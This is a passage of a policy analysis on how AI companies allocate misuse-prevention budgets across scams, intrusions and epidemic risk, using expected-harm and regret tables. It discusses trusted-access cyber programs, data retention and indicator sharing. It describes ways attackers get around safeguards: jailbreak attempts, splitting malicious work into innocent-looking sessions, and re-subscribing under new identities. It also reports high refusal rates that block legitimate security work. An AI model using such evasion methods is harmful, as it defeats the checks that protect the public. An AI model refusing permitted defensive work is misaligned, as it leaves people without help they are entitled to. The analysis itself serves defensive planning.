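| Autonomous intrusion | 500 | 10% | $4 million | $200 million | 1% | $2 million |
| Epidemic agent | 0.0015 | 20% | $10 trillion | $3 billion | 0.1% | $3 million |

The next million does more good if it is spent against the scams, even though the epidemic threat has 75 times their expected harm. Scammers reuse scripts and payment routes that the company can learn to recognize, whereas most of what prevents an epidemic is outside an AI company's control.

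Spending $1 million on the influence operation would cost more than it saved, but a smaller measure could still be worthwhile. If a $20,000 watchlist of websites that the operation can't easily abandon prevents 10% of the harm, it averts $200,000, or ten times its cost. The scam measure averts only four times its cost. The company should therefore compare measures rather than threats, and buy the watchlist first.

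The yearly chance of an epidemic in this example is 0.0015 × 20%, or 0.03%. Preventing 0.1% of a $10 trillion loss is worth $10 billion multiplied by that chance. The epidemic measure is therefore worth more than the scam measure when the yearly chance exceeds $4 million/$10 billion, or 0.04% (one in 2,500). It pays for itself at a yearly chance of 0.01%.

Suppose the company has $10 million, and each additional million spent on a threat averts 20% less harm than the one before. In the next table, each million in turn goes to the threat where it averts the most harm. The influence operation never receives a full million.

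| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Averted by the first $1 million against it | Rank among the four threats | Scams | Intrusion | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | $0.3 million | Fourth | $7 million | $3 million | $0 |
| 0.01% | $1 million | Third | $7 million | $3 million | $0 |
| 0.03% | $3 million | Second | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | First | $3 million | $0 | $7 million |
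| 0.3% | $30 million | First | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

A hundredfold change in one probability moves the epidemic threat from last place to first, so it gets all of the budget instead of none. Real estimates are about that uncertain. Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor with AI help at between 0.15% and 13% per year. That whole range is above the 0.04% break-even point, but the other terms are uncertain too. If the measure prevented 0.01% of the harm instead of 0.1%, the break-even point would rise to 0.4%, which is inside the range. Righetti also estimates 14,000 expected deaths per year if AI systems only help attackers make known viruses, and 50,000 if they also help identify dangerous new ones.

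The cost of even common crimes is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The FBI figure leaves out unreported crimes, while the larger one includes spending on defense. A company could change its priorities considerably by switching from one figure to the other.

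The share of harm prevented can be negative if a measure pushes attackers toward something worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a defender divides a budget between detecting attacks and preventing a catastrophe. Better detection reduces ordinary, reversible harm but diverts some attackers to the catastrophic target. Once attackers are capable enough, any spending on detection raises total risk, so the whole budget should go to prevention. This result depends on how strongly detection diverts attackers, which would be hard to measure.

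### When nobody can pin down the probability

Suppose the company knows only that the yearly chance of an epidemic is either 0.003% or 0.3%. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should use their average, about 0.15%, and spend $8 million of its $10 million on the epidemic threat. The larger figure accounts for almost all of that average. But the company may have no good reason to think the two are equally likely, and the right split of the budget depends heavily on the probability it assigns to each.

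The next table shows what several budgets would achieve. Any money not spent on the epidemic threat goes to defenses against scams and intrusions, wherever it averts the most harm. Regret is how much less harm a choice averts than the best choice would, given the true probability.

| Spent on the epidemic threat | Harm averted if the chance is 0.003% | Harm averted if the chance is 0.3% | Largest regret |
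|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20.7 million | $20.7 million | $113.2 million |
| $3 million | $17.8 million | $90.2 million | $43.6 million |
| $7 million | $10.9 million | $128.3 million | $9.7 million |
| All $10 million | $1.3 million | $133.9 million | $19.3 million |

A reserved minimum sets aside part of the budget for severe threats regardless of the latest estimate. Compared with spending nothing on the epidemic threat, a $3 million reserve loses $2.9 million of benefit if the risk is low and gains almost $70 million if it is high. The reserve also keeps a team in place, which matters if a new model raises the risk faster than the company can hire.

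This reasoning doesn't justify reserving $3 million rather than $1 million or $5 million. The reserved team may also go years without a real case to show whether its work helps, while other managers can point to scams they could have stopped with the same money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a similar proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers. The paper compares taking the computing power for safety from customers with taking it from research on stronger models. Which option gives up less depends on how much of the research computing could have served customers instead. A company setting a reserve for misuse likewise has to ask what its investigators would otherwise be doing, because moving them loses little if automated tools could have handled their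 cases.

Minimizing the worst regret doesn't require assigning odds. In the table, it means spending $7 million on the epidemic threat, since every other whole number of millions has a largest regret of at least $9.7 million. But the answer depends on which extremes the company considers, and would be only $4 million if the higher probability were 0.1% instead of 0.3%. The most extreme scenario anyone proposes can therefore determine the budget, however unlikely it is.

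The company could also pay for information first. If the two probabilities are equally likely, learning the true one before spending anything would be worth about $7 million, so a $1 million study that settled the question would be well worth its price. But a study that identified the right probability only 60% of the time would be worth about $3,000, because the company would still spend $7 million or $8 million on the epidemic threat whatever the result. Studies of rare catastrophes usually produce weak evidence, and attacks can happen before they are finished.

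A company can often learn how well a measure works more easily than how likely an attack is. A few weeks of testing could show whether a biology classifier stops skilled testers 20% or 90% of the time. Because the terms in the rule are multiplied together, a tenfold error in the share prevented matters as much as a tenfold error in the probability. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological risk, but they did identify which evidence was missing. A company could use a list of such gaps to decide what to study next.

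Spreading effort evenly may not work well against AI misuse. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) finds that it works well in a model of missile defense, even when the commander doesn't know which missiles are hardest to stop. But the commander sees every incoming missile and learns after each round which ones are left. A misuse team has neither advantage, and its threats differ far more in the harm they can do.

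### Defenses that serve both aims

Companies can partly avoid the choice by paying for measures that work against both returning actors and new ones. An identity check forces a banned user to find a new identity and a first-time attacker to give a name before using the most dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues represent such limits with a single multiplier on the harm from an AI model. It equals 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, less than 1 if the developer restricts access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download and modify the model. Lowering this multiplier reduces the harm from every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of access limits is the part of their risk model with the weakest evidence.

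Trusted access tries to reduce the burden these restrictions place on legitimate users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing software or someone planning to attack it. Under the system OpenAI introduced in August 2026, members of the Daybreak Blue tier use general models for authorized defensive work such as analyzing malware. Members of the Daybreak Red tier also get specialized models for more advanced tasks such as testing whether an exploit works, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

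Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest. Anthropic may reject an organization because it can't confirm the organization's identity, because a government might force the organization to share its access, or because the organization's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. These are plausible reasons for caution, but they exclude some people who only want to protect their own systems. A small hospital in a country Anthropic distrusts may need security help more than a large American bank does.

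Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals were already meeting high refusal rates from leading models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its limits on Astra will also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own security weaknesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's statement that safeguards for its Fable 5 model sent requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. A service with 10 million sessions a day could still interrupt almost 500,000 of them at that rate, and most of those users are probably harmless.

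The rule for spending should count these losses. Suppose a limit on hacking capabilities prevents $2 million a year in losses from attacks but stops defenders from fixing flaws that then cost $3 million, for a net loss of $1 million a year. The company then adds trusted access, which costs $300,000 a year to run, restores 80% of the lost defensive work and lets through 10% of the attacks that the limit would have stopped. The limit now prevents $1.8 million in losses from attacks and costs defenders $600,000, so the net benefit after running costs is $900,000 a year.

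Defensive measures can also cause indirect harm. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* includes delays for passengers wrongly matched to the no-fly list among the costs of American counterterrorism. It also includes about 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 from fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening, presumably because people drove instead. Similarly, if an AI company turns away a security researcher, the researcher may switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

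Companies can reduce the burden of a check by requiring it of fewer people. Anthropic, for example, can require one when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country. A determined actor can still get around the check. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks of being banned. People who pass honestly also have to trust the company and any contractor with copies of their documents.

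OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to users it considers higher risk, based on what it knows about their accounts. For these users, Astra refuses a wider range of requests, and monitoring covers more of the conversation. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Even at that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. A record of failed attempts can let OpenAI tighten the limits before one succeeds, though a legitimate security tester may produce a similar record.

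### Keeping data and sharing it

An attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that look innocent on their own. In one case Anthropic investigated, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards worked less well when he later spread the work over small sessions. A company can connect such sessions only if it keeps them for a while. The covert platform for life scientists used a service that kept no data, which hid the content of its requests.

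When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping data for 30 days, and Forrester notes that this overrode earlier agreements to keep none. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may see their records. After they objected, Anthropic developed the system described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, where automated tools look for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Warnings go to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

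This compromise should work well when a thief has stolen a customer's key, because the customer wants to know. It is much less useful if the customer is the attacker, and Anthropic would then have to rely on its other safeguards. Anthropic should therefore screen applicants to the program more carefully than it would if its own staff reviewed the warnings.

A company can help others defend themselves by sharing indicators from its own record, such as the web addresses and methods an attacker uses. For example, Anthropic could not stop the covert platform from using other companies' models by banning it, so Anthropic shared its findings with the companies affected.

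Sharing also spreads mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 account bans in the first half of 2026. If three other companies had copied all those bans without checking, each mistake would have cut the user off from four services instead of one. Sharing methods and web addresses is less risky than sharing names. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biological cases because it thought naming them could expose them to harm.

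Attackers can also read published indicators. When Anthropic described the network of fake dating apps, it published the network's web addresses and explained in general terms how the apps passed app store reviews. It shared more specific indicators, such as the studio's publisher identities in the stores, directly with Apple and Google. Withholding such details from the public makes it harder for the studio to know what to change, but it also leaves smaller app stores with less to search for.

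### What companies say they do

Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic as using both approaches. It updates its classifiers to catch techniques that dangerous actors have already used. Through Project Glasswing, it also gives selected partners early access to its most capable model and studies the model's hacking abilities, so that it can design safeguards before a wider release gives attackers access.

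OpenAI also prepares for both known and new jailbreaks. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes how, before releasing Astra, the company retested the model on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and used automated attackers to search for new ones. Retesting known jailbreaks takes little effort, and a company that skipped it would be vulnerable to attackers who tried old methods on each new model.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it later delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI took these steps because of that possible capability rather than an estimate of how many people would misuse it, an approach closer to minimizing regret than to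 maximizing the expected harm averted.

None of these accounts describes how the company divides its money, staff or computing between known patterns and new threats. They mention only the resources that go to individual measures. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to help defenders use its models, and it says watching Astra for unauthorized actions has a "significant compute cost." To judge whether either company divides its effort well, an outsider would need to know what it spends on each kind of threat and how much harm it expects an additional dollar to prevent there.
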